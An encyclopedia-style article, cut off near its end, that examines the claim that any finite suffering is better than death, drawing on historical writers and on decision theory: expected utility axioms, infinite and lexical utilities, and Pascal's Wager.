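# Infinite disutility of death and the priority of life over any finite suffering

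## The claim that any finite suffering is better than being dead

Some people say that they would go through any finite amount of suffering, however large, rather than be dead. The claim belongs partly to ethics, where philosophers ask whether being alive has a value that no suffering can cancel. It also belongs to decision theory, the study of how an agent with given preferences should choose, especially when the agent is unsure what will happen. Decision theorists usually describe preferences with numbers, higher for outcomes the agent likes more, so one way to represent the claim is to give death a value of minus infinity. Whether the claim requires an infinite number and whether someone who holds it can be rational depend on details that this short statement leaves out.

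The life-first preference is the preference for being alive with any finite amount of suffering over being dead. A person who has it can still want less pain, take painkillers and dread the dentist. The preference must hold for every finite amount of suffering, so someone who would bear ten years of agony to stay alive, but not ten thousand, has a very strong attachment to life but not the life-first preference.

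People who are in pain or thinking about their own death will get more help from a doctor, a crisis line or a friend than from utility theory.

### Who has held it

An early statement of this claim is a prayer in verse by Maecenas, the Roman statesman and patron of poets, which Seneca quoted to attack in the letter *On the Futility of Planning Ahead*. Maecenas offers to endure a palsied hand, a lame foot, a hunched back, loose teeth and finally crucifixion, as long as he stays alive. Seneca thought this contemptible. He held that what matters is how nobly a person lives, however short the time, and he thought Maecenas had misdescribed what he was praying for, since a lingering death is hardly a life. He also doubted that anyone would want to die slowly, which is hard to reconcile with his remark, a few lines later, that many people have betrayed their friends to live longer.

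The French poet La Fontaine put Maecenas's lines into the first series of his *Fables* (1668), at the end of a fable about a wretched man who calls for Death every day but begs it to leave as soon as it comes through the door. In the next fable, an exhausted old woodcutter throws down his load and calls Death, but when Death asks what he wants, he asks for help getting the wood onto his back again. La Fontaine closes with the couplet "Plutôt souffrir que mourir, / C'est la devise des hommes" ("Rather suffer than die, that is the motto of men"). This is weak evidence for the life-first preference, because the woodcutter's hunger, taxes, debt and lack of rest are far milder than crucifixion, and a man who prefers that life to death may still prefer death to some worse suffering.

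The Spanish philosopher Miguel de Unamuno recalled in *Tragic Sense of Life* (English translation 1921) that even as a child he was unmoved by the most frightening pictures of hell, because nothing seemed to him as horrible as nothingness. Later in the book he wrote that "It is better to live in pain than to cease to be in peace," because whoever suffers is alive, and whoever is alive still loves and hopes, even in hell. But in the next sentence he admitted that he had never been able to believe in hell. He was comparing nothingness, which he expected, with a torment he didn't believe in, so his calm as a child is less impressive than it first sounds.

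The view also has defenders online. One commenter on a discussion forum wrote that an eternity of torture in hell would be better than ceasing to exist, though an eternity of happiness would be much better still. The commenter later explained that torture and ceasing to exist both had infinitely negative utility, with a larger infinity for ceasing to exist. Another forum user would normally accept an hour of the worst pain they had known in exchange for three further hours of life, but would not want extra life consisting only of such pain. Unlike someone with the life-first preference, this user has a rate at which they would exchange pain for time alive.

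Unamuno and the commenter on hell both compare *endless* existence with none. Unamuno said that he wanted to live for ever, and he thought that people who lose faith in an immortal soul exaggerate the worth of "this poor transitory life". Someone could accept endless torment in order never to cease existing and still see no point in ten more years of torment before an inevitable death. So the claim about eternity does not entail the claim about finite suffering, even though the first sounds more extreme. Of these examples, Maecenas is the closest to the life-first preference, since he asked only for a little more time.

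Many people have disagreed with this claim. In Aeschylus's *Prometheus Bound* (in Smyth's 1922 translation), Io, driven from land to land by the gods, says that it is better to die once than to suffer all her life. Prometheus, who is chained to a rock and cannot die, replies that she would hardly bear his suffering, from which death would have freed him. His suffering has no end in view, so his complaint is not a direct objection to a claim about finite suffering. Io's comes closer to being one, because she would rather die than go on suffering even though her life will end.

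An essay on another internet forum named the two camps "endurists", who regard death as the worst thing that can happen to a person, and "serenists", who regard extreme suffering as the worst. The author admitted to leaning serenist. Several readers objected that this was a false dichotomy. They argued that people differ by degree, since everyone will put up with some suffering to stay alive and nearly everyone has a limit. The author replied that the dispute was about whether any limit exists.

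The author was right on that narrow point, because any given person either has or lacks an amount of suffering at which they would rather be dead. But the two definitions do not match. A person whose limit is a thousand years of torture is a serenist by the test of limits, but would not call suffering the worst of all evils. The test of limits is the useful one, and an endurist by that test is someone with the life-first preference.

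It is also hard to show from behaviour that anyone passes this test, because however much suffering a person has endured, that doesn't show they would endure every finite amount. The essay cites prisoners in the Soviet camps of Kolyma who fought for scraps of food although, according to the essay, they had nothing but more suffering ahead of them. Even if that account is accurate and hope played no part, the prisoners' conduct would show only that their limits, if they had any, lay beyond what the camp had inflicted so far.

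### Preference, welfare and moral rules

Much of the disagreement between endurists and serenists comes from conflating claims about what someone prefers, what is good for people, and what people are permitted to do.

When Unamuno recalls the pictures of hell, he reports his own preference, and whether the report is true depends on what he would rather have. Such a report may be mistaken. A critic of the forum commenter thought that any professional torturer could make him choose death fairly quickly, and people in La Fontaine's fables make the opposite mistake, wishing for death until it comes. But proving that the person would be better off with something else doesn't refute the report, because people can prefer what they know is bad for them, as smokers do.

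When Unamuno writes that living in pain is *better* than ceasing to be in peace, he has moved to a claim about welfare, meaning how well or badly things go for a person, and he intends it to hold for everybody. But someone can prefer to stay alive even when living is worse for them, just as someone can want a cigarette that is bad for them. A woman in severe pain may want very much to live until her son comes home from sea, and agree that the weeks of waiting will be bad for her. Her reason for preferring to stay alive has little to do with how those weeks go for her. Seneca's complaint about Maecenas is also mostly evaluative, since he thinks that Maecenas wants something not worth having.

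A moral rule against ending life is also distinct from the life-first preference, because the rule applies to acts. The essay on endurists and serenists gives the Catholic Church as the clearest example of pure endurism because it never permits suicide, however hopeless the suffering. This classification is wrong, or at least hasty. A Catholic can hope and pray that a dying father's pain will soon be over while believing that nobody may end his life. Such a person accepts the rule without having the life-first preference on the father's behalf. Conversely, someone who would personally choose any torment over death may think that other people should decide for themselves.

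The essay's author also extended the label to the view that having children is always acceptable, however much they will suffer. One reader distinguished the two cases, replying that he did not accept death for people who already exist and, for that reason, saw no sense in creating people with short lives.

La Fontaine's French presents the maxim as a motto that people have. In a single line, the English verse translation turns this observation into approval by calling the maxim "manly" and "a right".

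The mathematics of utility directly describes only preferences. If some assignment of numbers represents a life-first agent, the agent's preferences have a certain structure. It does not follow that a life in agony is good for the agent, still less that anyone has a duty to go on living. Each conclusion needs its own further premise.

### Lotteries, utility and the four axioms

An agent prefers tea to coffee if, given the choice, they would rather have tea. In decision theory, a lottery is a set of possible outcomes, each with a probability. For example, a picnic planned for tomorrow is a lottery if there is a 70 per cent chance of sun and a 30 per cent chance of rain.

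A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes to represent an agent's preferences. If tea gets 2 and coffee gets 1, the agent prefers tea. If the agent only ever chooses between guaranteed outcomes, only the order of the numbers matters, so 200 and −5 would represent the same preference.

Once chances come in, the gaps between the numbers matter too. In 1947 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that, for any agent whose preferences satisfy four axioms, there is a utility function with a very convenient property. To compare two lotteries, multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability and add up the results. The agent always prefers the lottery with the higher total, which is its expected utility. The axioms are these:

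- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. A diner looking at soup and salad can name a favourite or honestly not mind, but is never simply unable to compare them.
- Transitivity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C. Someone who likes tea more than coffee and coffee more than water likes tea more than water.
- Independence: a preference between two lotteries is unchanged when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with a third. If you would rather go to Paris than to Rome, you would also rather have "Paris on heads, stay at home on tails" than "Rome on heads, stay at home on tails".
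- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, some lottery between A and C is better than B and some other is worse. Someone who prefers a concert to an evening at home, and an evening at home to a broken leg, will set out for the concert if the chance of breaking a leg on the way is small enough, and will stay in if it is large enough.

Continuity lets a theorist assign numerical utilities to outcomes. Suppose an agent prefers a sunny picnic to a day in a museum, and a day in a museum to a picnic in the rain. If the sunny picnic has a utility of 1 and the rainy one a utility of 0, the museum's utility is the chance of sun at which the agent is indifferent between the picnic and the museum. If that chance is 70 per cent, the museum has a utility of 0.7.

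The numbers 0 and 1 for the two ends are arbitrary, like the numbers given to the freezing and boiling points of water on a thermometer. Once they are set, the agent's choices determine every utility in between. These utilities describe how the agent chooses between gambles, and need not measure how much the agent enjoys museums or how good museums are for them.

Defenders of the other three axioms often argue that a bookmaker could take money for certain from an agent who broke them. That argument does not usually apply to continuity. In the theorem, continuity excludes agents who value some outcomes above others by more than any finite amount, and a life-first agent seems to be one of these.

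### Sure outcomes and risky ones

A standard choice will help test that suspicion. At the end of a set period, the agent is either dead (D) or alive after s years of agony (A(s)). The agony has constant intensity, so s measures how much of it there is, and the period is as long as the agony requires. The agent does not expect later happiness to make up for the agony, since otherwise choosing to live might show only that the agent was waiting for better days. For simplicity, we treat D as the same outcome however long the period lasts, ignoring when death comes and how long the agent would otherwise have lived.

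An agent has the life-first preference *under certainty* if they prefer A(s) to D for every finite s, when each outcome is sure. Assume they also dislike agony. They then rank A(0), life without agony, highest, followed by A(1), A(2) and so on without end, with D below all of them.

An agent has the life-first preference *under risk* if they think no finite relief from suffering justifies any added probability of death. This is a much stronger condition than the preference under certainty. Suppose that the agent faces twenty years of agony, and a surgeon offers an operation that would end it at once but has a one in a million chance of killing them. An agent with only the preference under certainty may accept, because they are only committed to choosing the agony over certain death. An agent with the preference under risk must refuse, even if the chance of death were one in a billion and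 the agony would last twenty thousand years.

The preference under risk implies the preference under certainty. Sure death is the extreme case of an added probability of death, so an agent who accepts no added probability will not accept sure death either. The converse does not hold. The agent in the surgeon's office prefers A(0) to A(20) and A(20) to D. If their preferences satisfy continuity, some lottery between A(0) and D is better than A(20), so they would accept some chance of death, possibly far below one in a million, to be rid of the agony. An agent with the preference under risk would accept no such chance, and therefore violates continuity. Ranking D last among sure outcomes does not by itself violate continuity. That ranking puts death below every finite amount of agony but does not settle how far below, so going from "worse than all of them" to "infinitely worse" requires an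 argument.

Maecenas, La Fontaine, Unamuno and the commenter on hell all discuss certain outcomes, without mentioning probabilities. Maecenas could therefore take a sea voyage to see a better doctor without contradicting his verses, and someone who agrees with Unamuno's maxim could still cross a busy road to buy aspirin, even though both would be risking death to relieve suffering.

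## Ranking death below all finite suffering with real numbers, and with minus infinity

If outcomes are certain, a preference for life with any finite amount of suffering over death can be represented with a finite utility for death, because the utility of life can keep falling as suffering increases without ever reaching that of death.

### Ordinary numbers are enough when outcomes are sure

A utility scale can rank death below every finite amount of agony without using infinite numbers. For example, s years of agony can have a utility of −s/(s+1), and death a utility of −2. Life without agony then has a utility of 0, one year of agony −1/2, nine years −9/10, and a million years slightly above −1. Each extra year lowers the utility, but it never reaches −1, so it always stays above the utility of death.

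An agent who ranks lotteries by their expected utility on this scale also satisfies all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Completeness and transitivity hold because expected utilities are real numbers, which are ordered. Independence holds because mixing two lotteries with a third, in the same proportion, shrinks the gap between them without closing or reversing it. Continuity can be illustrated with A(0), A(1) and D, which have utilities of 0, −0.5 and −2. A lottery between A(0) and D with a 10 per cent chance of death has an expected utility of −0.2, which is better than A(1), a year of agony. With a 90 per cent chance of death, the expected utility is −1.8, which is worse. The same method works for any three outcomes the agent ranks in order.

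So a person can prefer any finite agony to death and still be an orthodox maximiser of expected utility, but they will take risks with their life. Suppose a surgeon can end s years of agony at once, with a probability r of killing the patient. The operation has an expected utility of −2r, so it is worth having if r is less than half of s/(s+1). The person would accept any risk of death up to 25 per cent to escape one year of agony, and almost 50 per cent to escape an enormous amount.

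Those are big risks for someone who ranks death below everything else. But −2 was an arbitrary choice, and giving death a lower value makes the agent more careful. The table gives the risk at which the agent is indifferent between the operation and the agony.

| Years of agony escaped | Utility of the agony | Break-even risk with death at −2 | Break-even risk with death at −1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
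| 1 | −0.5 | 25% | 1 in 2,000,000 |
| 20 | −0.952 | 47.6% | 1 in 1,050,000 |
| 1,000 | −0.999 | 49.95% | 1 in 1,001,000 |
| 1,000,000 | −0.999999 | 49.99995% | 1 in 1,000,001 |

If death has a utility of −1,000,000, the agent refuses a one-in-a-million risk of death however much agony the operation would end, but would still accept a risk of one in three million to escape a single year of agony. Lowering death's utility further shrinks the acceptable risk but never reduces it to zero, so no real number is low enough to represent the life-first preference under risk.

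### If suffering adds up without limit

In this example, the first year of agony lowers the agent's utility by 1/2, but the second lowers it by only 1/6. A simpler assumption is that every year counts the same, so that s years of agony have a utility of −s. Death must then have some finite utility −M, so any agony longer than M years is worse than death. If M is a million, the agent would rather die than suffer for 1,000,001 years. With a larger M, it takes more years of agony to make death preferable, but some finite number is always enough. The same is true of any utility that falls without limit as the agony gets longer. An agent with real-valued utilities can therefore have the life-first preference under certainty only if the disutility of agony is bounded, meaning that it never exceeds some fixed amount.

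The axioms lead to the same result without any formula, and the derivation shows what boundedness means for a person's choices. The agent prefers A(0) to A(1) and A(1) to D. By continuity, there is some risk r of death that they would accept to escape one year of agony. Replacing death in that gamble with s years of agony improves it, by independence, because the agent prefers any finite agony to death. The agent must therefore prefer a chance r of s years of agony, and otherwise none, to one year for certain. The same r works for every s. With death at −2, for example, the agent would rather face a 24 per cent chance of a billion years of agony than be sure of a single year.

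Many people will find this hard to accept, and other cases are stranger. The agent who assigns death a utility of −2 would accept a risk of death of nearly 25 per cent to escape one year of agony. Facing a million years of agony, the same agent would refuse a 0.1 per cent risk of death to shorten it to a thousand. On this scale a thousand years is already almost as bad as agony can get, so sparing the agent the other 999,000 is worth very little.

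Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call a theory timid if it permits someone to pass up an arbitrarily large gain to prevent a tiny increase in risk. This agent is timid in that sense. But the alternatives are unattractive, since they show that a theory that isn't timid must either be reckless, giving up any sure thing for a tiny chance of something enormous, or deny that "better than" is transitive.

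The philosopher Derek Parfit objected more directly to bounds on the badness of suffering. In *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, Parfit (2016) considered the view that extra happy people add less and less value as their number grows, up to some limit. He thought that nobody could defend the same claim about people whose lives are full of suffering, because "the badness of more such suffering would never decline". He was discussing the number of people who suffer. Applying his claim to the years of one life is a further step, but a natural one if the agony has constant intensity, since the millionth year then hurts as much as the first.

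But utilities need not measure how much anything hurts. Someone can agree that a million years of agony contain a million times as much pain as one year, and still not want a tiny chance of the million years to determine their decisions. Parfit's point counts against this person only if people ought to weigh pains in proportion to their size and probability.

That proportional rule has serious problems of its own. An agent for whom s years of agony have a utility of −s would choose twenty years of agony for certain over a one-in-a-trillion chance of twenty-one trillion years. The philosopher Russell calls it Fanaticism to hold that for every bad outcome, some tiny chance of extreme disaster is worse. Russell finds the arguments unstable, because general principles about ignoring what happens in distant places and times, and about how to respond to new information, count against Fanaticism,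 but restricted versions of them support it.

A coin-tossing game poses a problem for the proportional rule. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The player gets two years of agony if that takes one toss, four if it takes two, eight if it takes three, and so on. Each possible length adds one year to the expected total, so the expected agony is infinite, even though the player is certain to suffer for only a finite time. An agent with a utility of −s would choose any fixed number of years, or certain death at −M, over playing. An agent with a utility of −s/(s+1) regards the game as about as bad as three and a quarter years of agony for certain, which is at least a reasonable answer. A forum post, *Utilitarianism is irrational or self-undermining*, reproduces an argument by Russell and Isaacs that unbounded utilities expose an agent to a money pump, a series of trades that each look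 acceptable but together leave the agent worse off. A bounded utility function avoids the problem. According to the post, it would also undermine utilitarianism, but that objection concerns adding up the welfare of many people, so it doesn't apply to someone ranking their own possible futures.

A life-first agent can also set the bound so high that its odd consequences arise only in extreme cases. Suppose that s years of agony have a utility of −s/(1 + s/1,000,000,000), and death has a utility of −2,000,000,000. Over a hundred years, the disutility of agony is proportional to its length to within one part in ten million. The agent still ignores the difference between enormous and even more enormous agonies, but only when the agonies last billions of years or the chances are around one in a billion. For a single person's preferences, this seems a minor drawback. Someone who insists that every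 extra year counts in full at any odds cannot combine the life-first preference with real-valued utilities.

### Death at minus infinity

Mathematicians often add two elements, ∞ and −∞, to the real numbers and call the result the extended real numbers. Bartha (2007), in *Taking Stock of Infinite Value*, sets out the usual rules. Every real number lies between −∞ and ∞. Adding a real number to −∞ gives −∞, and so does multiplying −∞ by any positive number, however small. Zero times an infinite value is 0 by convention, so an outcome with zero probability does not affect the total.

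Let s years of agony have a utility of −s, and death a utility of −∞. Suffering now adds up without limit, and death is still worse than any finite amount of it. The agent also refuses the surgeon's operation however small the risk of death, because even a one-in-a-billion chance of death gives the operation an expected utility of −∞, which is below the −20 from refusing. This seems to be what the preference under risk requires.

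The trouble begins when no option is free of risk. A one-in-a-billion chance of death, with a painless life otherwise, has an expected utility of

0.000000001 × (−∞) + 0.999999999 × 0 = −∞.

Certain death also has a utility of −∞. An agent who follows these numbers is indifferent between the two.

Suppose a patient with a burst appendix will certainly die without surgery and has a 99 per cent chance of surviving with it. If death has a utility of −∞, both options have an expected utility of −∞, so the patient has no reason to have the operation, although death is what they most want to avoid. Lehmann, in *Nonstandard numbers for qualitative decision making*, describes a similar patient, who will die within weeks without treatment and would choose surgery at any chance of success, however slim. Lehmann thinks that nobody should dismiss this preference as irrational, and accounts for it by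 giving infinite utility to a long and happy life. Giving death a utility of −∞ instead would remove the patient's reason for choosing surgery.

Valuing death at minus infinity does not even capture the life-first preference under risk, which rules out any *added* probability of death. Someone who already has a one-in-a-billion chance of dying today might be able to get rid of a headache by raising that chance to 50 per cent. Both options have an expected value of −∞, so this person would have no objection to the exchange. Added risk makes an option worse on this scale only if the starting risk is zero.

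On this scale, dying in agony is also no worse than dying peacefully. If a year of torture comes before death, the total is −1 + (−∞), which is still −∞. Most people who fear death would still care a great deal which happened to them.

### Which axioms fail

Bartha shows that an outcome with a utility of plus infinity violates three standard conditions on rational preference. With the signs reversed, the same proofs apply to death if it has a utility of minus infinity.

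The first axiom to fail is independence, which requires an agent who prefers one option to another to keep that preference when both are mixed with the same chance of a third outcome. The agent prefers A(0), life without agony, to A(20), twenty years of agony. But if each is mixed with a one-in-a-billion chance of death, both lotteries have an expected utility of −∞, so the agent is indifferent between them.

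The agent also has no preference for the safer of two lotteries. If two lotteries have the same two prizes, a sensible person wants the one with the better chance of the better prize. But when the prizes are A(0) and D, a lottery with a 1 per cent chance of death and one with a 99 per cent chance both have an expected utility of −∞, so the agent doesn't mind which they get. Bartha proves that anyone who satisfies independence, and who treats a lottery over lotteries according to the ordinary rules of probability, must prefer the safer lottery, so this failure follows from the failure of independence.

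Continuity requires some lottery between A(0) and D to be better than A(20). But every lottery between A(0) and D includes some chance of death, so its expected utility is −∞, which is less than −20, and none is better than A(20). The expected utility stays at −∞ however small the chance of death is, and jumps to 0 only when that chance is zero.

Some of these failures matter more than others. A person who would accept no risk of death for any relief has already rejected continuity, and whether rationality permits that is a separate question. But nobody who wants to stay alive is indifferent between a 1 per cent and a 99 per cent chance of dying. Assigning death a utility of −∞ introduces this indifference and so misrepresents the person's preferences.

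Lehmann defends some violations of independence. Suppose that two lotteries offer the same chance of a week in Hawaii, and the second also gives the losers a free magazine. Independence requires a buyer who likes the magazine to prefer the second lottery, but Lehmann thinks that a buyer focused on Hawaii could reasonably be indifferent. Indifference is plausible when only a magazine is at stake. It is far less plausible when two lotteries carry the same one-in-a-billion chance of death, and the survivors get a painless life in one and twenty years of agony in the other. The outcomes that differ now occur in 999,999,999 cases out of a billion, and they determine whether the person's life is good or terrible.

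### Adding something infinitely good

Expected utilities exist in all the cases so far, but they may not exist if some outcome also has a utility of plus infinity. Suppose the agent believes that there might be a heaven, gives endless happiness there a utility of ∞, and thinks that each action carries some chance of heaven and some chance of simply being dead. The expected utility of every action then contains the sum ∞ − ∞, which is undefined in the extended real numbers.

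This sum is left undefined because giving it an ordinary value leads to a contradiction. Suppose ∞ − ∞ were some ordinary number c. ∞ + 1 is the same as ∞, so ∞ + 1 − ∞ must also be c. But regrouping the terms gives (∞ − ∞) + 1, which is c + 1, and no ordinary number equals itself plus one. One could instead stipulate that ∞ − ∞ is −∞, so that any chance of death outweighs any chance of heaven. This avoids that contradiction, but it assumes an answer to a question we were using the utilities to decide, and someone else could stipulate +∞. Choosing −∞ would also leave every action tied at −∞.

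An agent whose options all tie can at least say that any of them will do. Undefined expected utilities are worse in this respect because they leave the agent with no ranking at all, so completeness fails too.

### What writers on Pascal's Wager say about the ties

Most philosophical writing about these defects concerns heaven. In the seventeenth century, the mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that a rational person should "wager for God", that is, take steps to become a believer. If God exists, the believer gains something of infinite value, and everything else at stake is finite. Any positive probability that God exists, multiplied by infinity, is infinite, so the expected utility of wagering for God is infinite, while that of wagering against is finite. Readers disagree about whether Pascal also thought damnation was infinitely bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager*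 lists Michael Martin among those who give it a value of −∞, and Howard Sobel among those who take it to be finite.

The argument does not depend on how probable God's existence is. Hájek (2003), in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, argues that this apparent strength ruins it. Suppose someone tosses a coin and wagers for God only if it lands heads. Half of infinity is infinity, so this plan is as good as wagering outright. So is wagering for God only if a lottery ticket wins. Hájek adds that someone who ignores the question and has a beer should still give some positive probability to ending up a believer, so having a beer also has infinite expected utility. Every action therefore comes out equally good. Hájek concludes that using such infinite utilities in decision theory leads to absurdity.

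The argument is even stronger when the infinite outcome is death. Hájek has to persuade committed atheists that they might end up believing, and he appeals to a contested principle that rational people give a positive probability to everything that isn't contradictory. People don't need that principle to see that they might die on the way to work, or in bed if they stay at home. If death has a utility of −∞, any chance of death gives an action an expected utility of −∞, so going to work and staying in bed are both as bad as certain death.

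Hájek quotes an example from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in which an agent can have either a 99 per cent or a 1 per cent chance of heaven. Jeffrey thought it clear that the agent would and should strongly prefer the first, although both have infinite expected utility. George Schlesinger proposed that when expected utilities tie at infinity, the agent should choose the action with the better chance of the prize. For death, this would mean choosing the action with the smaller chance of dying, which is the right result for the patient with the burst appendix. But the rule is an addition to expected utility theory, and Hájek reports that Roy Sorensen and others complained that it was ad hoc. It also cannot rank two treatments that carry the same risk of death when one hurts more.

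Hájek also considers replacing infinity with a finite number large enough that even the most sceptical person who gives God some real chance of existing would have reason to wager. The same repair works surprisingly well for death. Let s years of agony have a utility of −s, and suppose that an agent never faces a choice involving more than a hundred years of agony, and that whenever its options differ in their risk of death, they differ by at least one in a trillion. If death has any utility below minus one hundred trillion, this agent will always choose the option with the smaller risk of death, because a trillionth of that disutility exceeds a hundred years of agony. All four axioms hold, and two options tie only if they carry the same risk of death and the same expected suffering.

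This agent does not have the life-first preference in either form. A long enough agony would make them prefer death, and they would accept a small enough risk of death to escape even one year of agony. But if they never face agony that long or a risk that small, nobody could tell from their behaviour that they lack the preference under risk.

### Bartha's relative utilities

Bartha has a different remedy, which is to measure the utility of one outcome relative to another instead of giving each outcome its own number. He measures both from a third outcome, which he calls the base-point and which is at least as bad as either. In the earlier example, the museum has a utility of 0.7 relative to the sunny picnic, with the rainy picnic as base-point.

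With death as the base-point, we can measure the utility of twenty years of agony, A(20), relative to life without agony, A(0). For most people, this relative utility would be the chance of survival at which an operation to end the agony became just worth having. An agent with the life-first preference under risk would refuse the operation at any chance of survival below 100 per cent, so the relative utility of A(20) is 1. A(0) also has a relative utility of 1, even though the agent would much rather have no agony. Death has a relative utility of 0, so the expected relative utility of any option is the probability of surviving. Certain death scores 0 and a one-in-a-billion risk of death scores 0.999999999, so they no longer tie.

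Bartha proves that this method works for any agent who satisfies the standard axioms other than continuity. Such an agent still satisfies independence and prefers safer lotteries, and Schlesinger's rule follows from the theory without a separate assumption.

In one of Bartha's examples, a highwayman is robbing a man called Alex, who can run or co-operate. If the robber is vicious and fit, Alex dies either way, but more brutally if he runs. If the robber is vicious but slow, Alex escapes by running and dies by co-operating. If the robber isn't vicious, Alex survives either way. Alex gives any murder a value of −∞, so both options are worth −∞. It is still clear that he should run, since only running can save him from a killer. With brutal murder as the base-point, both kinds of murder score 0 and, on a further assumption that Bartha defends as prudent, every outcome in which Alex survives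 scores 1. Running then scores better than co-operating against the vicious but slow robber, and equally well against the others.

However, this first comparison treats twenty years of agony and none as equal. If two treatments would kill the patient in exactly the same circumstances, and one is less painful whenever the patient survives, Bartha's procedure breaks the tie by eliminating the more painful one. The procedure has more difficulty if neither treatment is less painful in every case, for instance if one means a year of agony for every survivor and the other means three years for some and none for the rest. Bartha's next step would be to move the base-point up to the worst remaining outcome, but that is still death, so the scores stay the same. The agent would have to use independence to set aside the shared risk of death and compare the agonies separately.

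In *Infinity in Pascal's Wager*, Oppy also objects to Bartha's assumption that probabilities are ordinary real numbers. He argues that if infinite utilities are respectable, then so are infinitesimal probabilities, which are above zero but smaller than any positive real number. This also matters for a life-first agent, because an infinitesimal risk of death might be worth taking even to avoid a finite amount of agony.

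Bartha's approach also treats infinite value as a description of someone's preferences rather than a reason for them. Pascal is usually read as starting from the infinite value of salvation and concluding that any chance of it is worth any finite sacrifice. Bartha thinks this reverses the order, because giving salvation infinite relative utility already means being willing to make the sacrifice. The argument therefore gives no reason to someone who isn't willing. Similarly, saying that death has a utility of minus infinity gives no reason to refuse the surgeon's operation, since it only restates the refusal, and does so inaccurately.

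### Why death is easier to repair than heaven

Hájek doubts that any repair can rescue Pascal's argument. Pascal thought of salvation as the best thing possible, so adding to it should make no difference, as in ∞ + 1 = ∞. But a one-half chance of salvation should be worth less than certain salvation, and half of ∞ is still ∞. If one replaces ∞ with a number that shrinks when halved, that number also grows when one is added to it, so salvation is no longer the best thing possible. Hájek (2018) returned to how best to state the argument in *The (In)validity of Pascal’s Wager*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal’s Wager* mentions one version, apparently valid, that assigns ∞ to salvation and −∞ to damnation. In that version, tossing a coin to decide whether to believe no longer ties with believing outright, because the coin toss's expected utility contains ∞ − ∞ and is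 undefined.

A life-first agent does not face Hájek's dilemma, because they need death only to be worse than any finite amount of suffering while alive, not to be the worst thing possible. They can say that a painful death is worse than a peaceful one, and that two chances in a billion of dying are worse than one. Using ∞ would erase these distinctions, because adding to it or multiplying it by a positive probability leaves it unchanged. The agent can instead use richer kinds of utility that Hájek rejects as accounts of Pascal's heaven, such as ordered lists of numbers or the hyperreal numbers. *Hyperreal Expected Utilities and Pascal's Wager* (Herzberg 2011) gives a version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem for the hyperreals.

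## Lexical and non-Archimedean utilities that put survival first

Someone with the life-first preference under risk cares about both the chance of dying and the amount of agony, but never accepts a greater chance of dying in exchange for less agony. The simplest utility function for such a person assigns each outcome two numbers instead of one.

### Two numbers for each outcome

A lexical utility function can assign death the utility (−1, 0) and a life with s years of agony the utility (0, −s). The utility of a lottery is the expectation of each number taken separately, so a 1 per cent chance of death, with twenty years of agony otherwise, has a utility of (−0.01, −19.8). Lotteries are ranked the way a dictionary orders words, by the first number, and by the second only if the first numbers are exactly equal. Avoiding death therefore has lexical priority over avoiding agony.

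The left-hand number is minus the probability of dying. An agent with this utility always chooses the option with the lowest risk of death and, if several options tie, the one among them with the least expected agony. The patient with the burst appendix therefore has the operation, though there was no reason to have it when death had a utility of minus infinity.

Lexical utilities satisfy independence, as real-valued utilities do, because mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery shrinks the gaps in both numbers by the same proportion. Suppose that life without agony, A(0), and life with twenty years of agony, A(20), each carry a one-in-a-billion chance of death. These two lotteries tied when death had a utility of minus infinity, but now their utilities are (−0.000000001, 0) and (−0.000000001, −19.99999998). The risks of death are equal, so the agent compares the agony and still prefers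 the lottery without it.

Continuity fails, as it must for anyone who puts life first under risk. A lottery that gives death with probability r and A(0) otherwise has utility (−r, 0), which ranks below A(20)'s utility of (0, −20) for every r above zero.

Death's utility could be (−1, 500) or (−1, −7,000,000) instead of (−1, 0) without changing any of the agent's choices, so the 0 doesn't imply that being dead is as comfortable as a life without agony. The right-hand numbers matter only when two lotteries have the same chance of death, and death then contributes the same amount to both. Death's right-hand number does affect choices if some deaths are worse than others. If a peaceful death is (−1, 0) and a death after a year of torture is (−1, −1), the agent prefers the peaceful one, as most people would.

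The agent can also decide separately whether to put a bound on how bad suffering can be. With real-valued utilities, it needed a bound to rank death below every finite agony. Here the right-hand number can be −s, which is unbounded, or −s/(s+1), which is bounded, and the choice affects only how the agent ranks lotteries with equal risks of death. In the coin-tossing game with infinite expected agony, −s gives no real value for the right-hand number, but the agent would still rather play than accept a one-in-a-billion chance of death. With −s/(s+1), the value is finite, as before.

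*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) proves that any agent whose preferences meet certain conditions must have a utility of this form. The paper is about machines that learn from rewards, and its "unsafe" outcome corresponds to death here. Its Safety First axiom holds that a lottery with any chance of the unsafe outcome is worse than every lottery with none. If the agent's preferences also satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence, as well as continuity among the safe lotteries, then the unsafe outcome can have the utility (−1, 0) and each safe outcome (0, u), where u is an ordinary real-valued utility.

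Safety First compares some risk of death with no risk, but people usually have to choose between two risks. Independence extends the principle to those choices. Suppose one option has a 1.0-in-a-million risk of death and another has a 1.1-in-a-million risk. Independence allows the agent to set aside the 1.0-in-a-million chance of death that both options share. That leaves a choice between no risk and a small one, so Safety First favors the first option.

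Economists have used the same structure for money. *An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty* (Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel, 1989) describes John Chipman's model of an investor who first minimises the chance of ruin and then, among investments with equal chances of ruin, maximises expected wealth. This investor would give up any amount of expected wealth to reduce the chance of ruin by one in a trillion. It is hard to believe that real investors behave this way. Shakerinava and colleagues concede that lexical goals suit only cases in which people can't trade one goal against another, and that such cases may be less common in practice.

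### Hausner's theorem

In 1954, the mathematician Melvin Hausner proved a version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem without the continuity axiom. He showed that if an agent's preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence, a list of utility functions like these represents them. The agent compares expected utilities on the first function, moves to the next only in an exact tie, and so on. Conversely, any preferences represented by such a list satisfy the three axioms. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had briefly considered the idea.

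If the only possible outcomes are no agony, one year of agony, and death, then the chances of death and of a year's agony determine a lottery. We can plot each lottery as a point on a graph, with the chance of death on the horizontal axis and the chance of agony on the vertical axis. Exchanging one lottery for another is then a move from one point to another.

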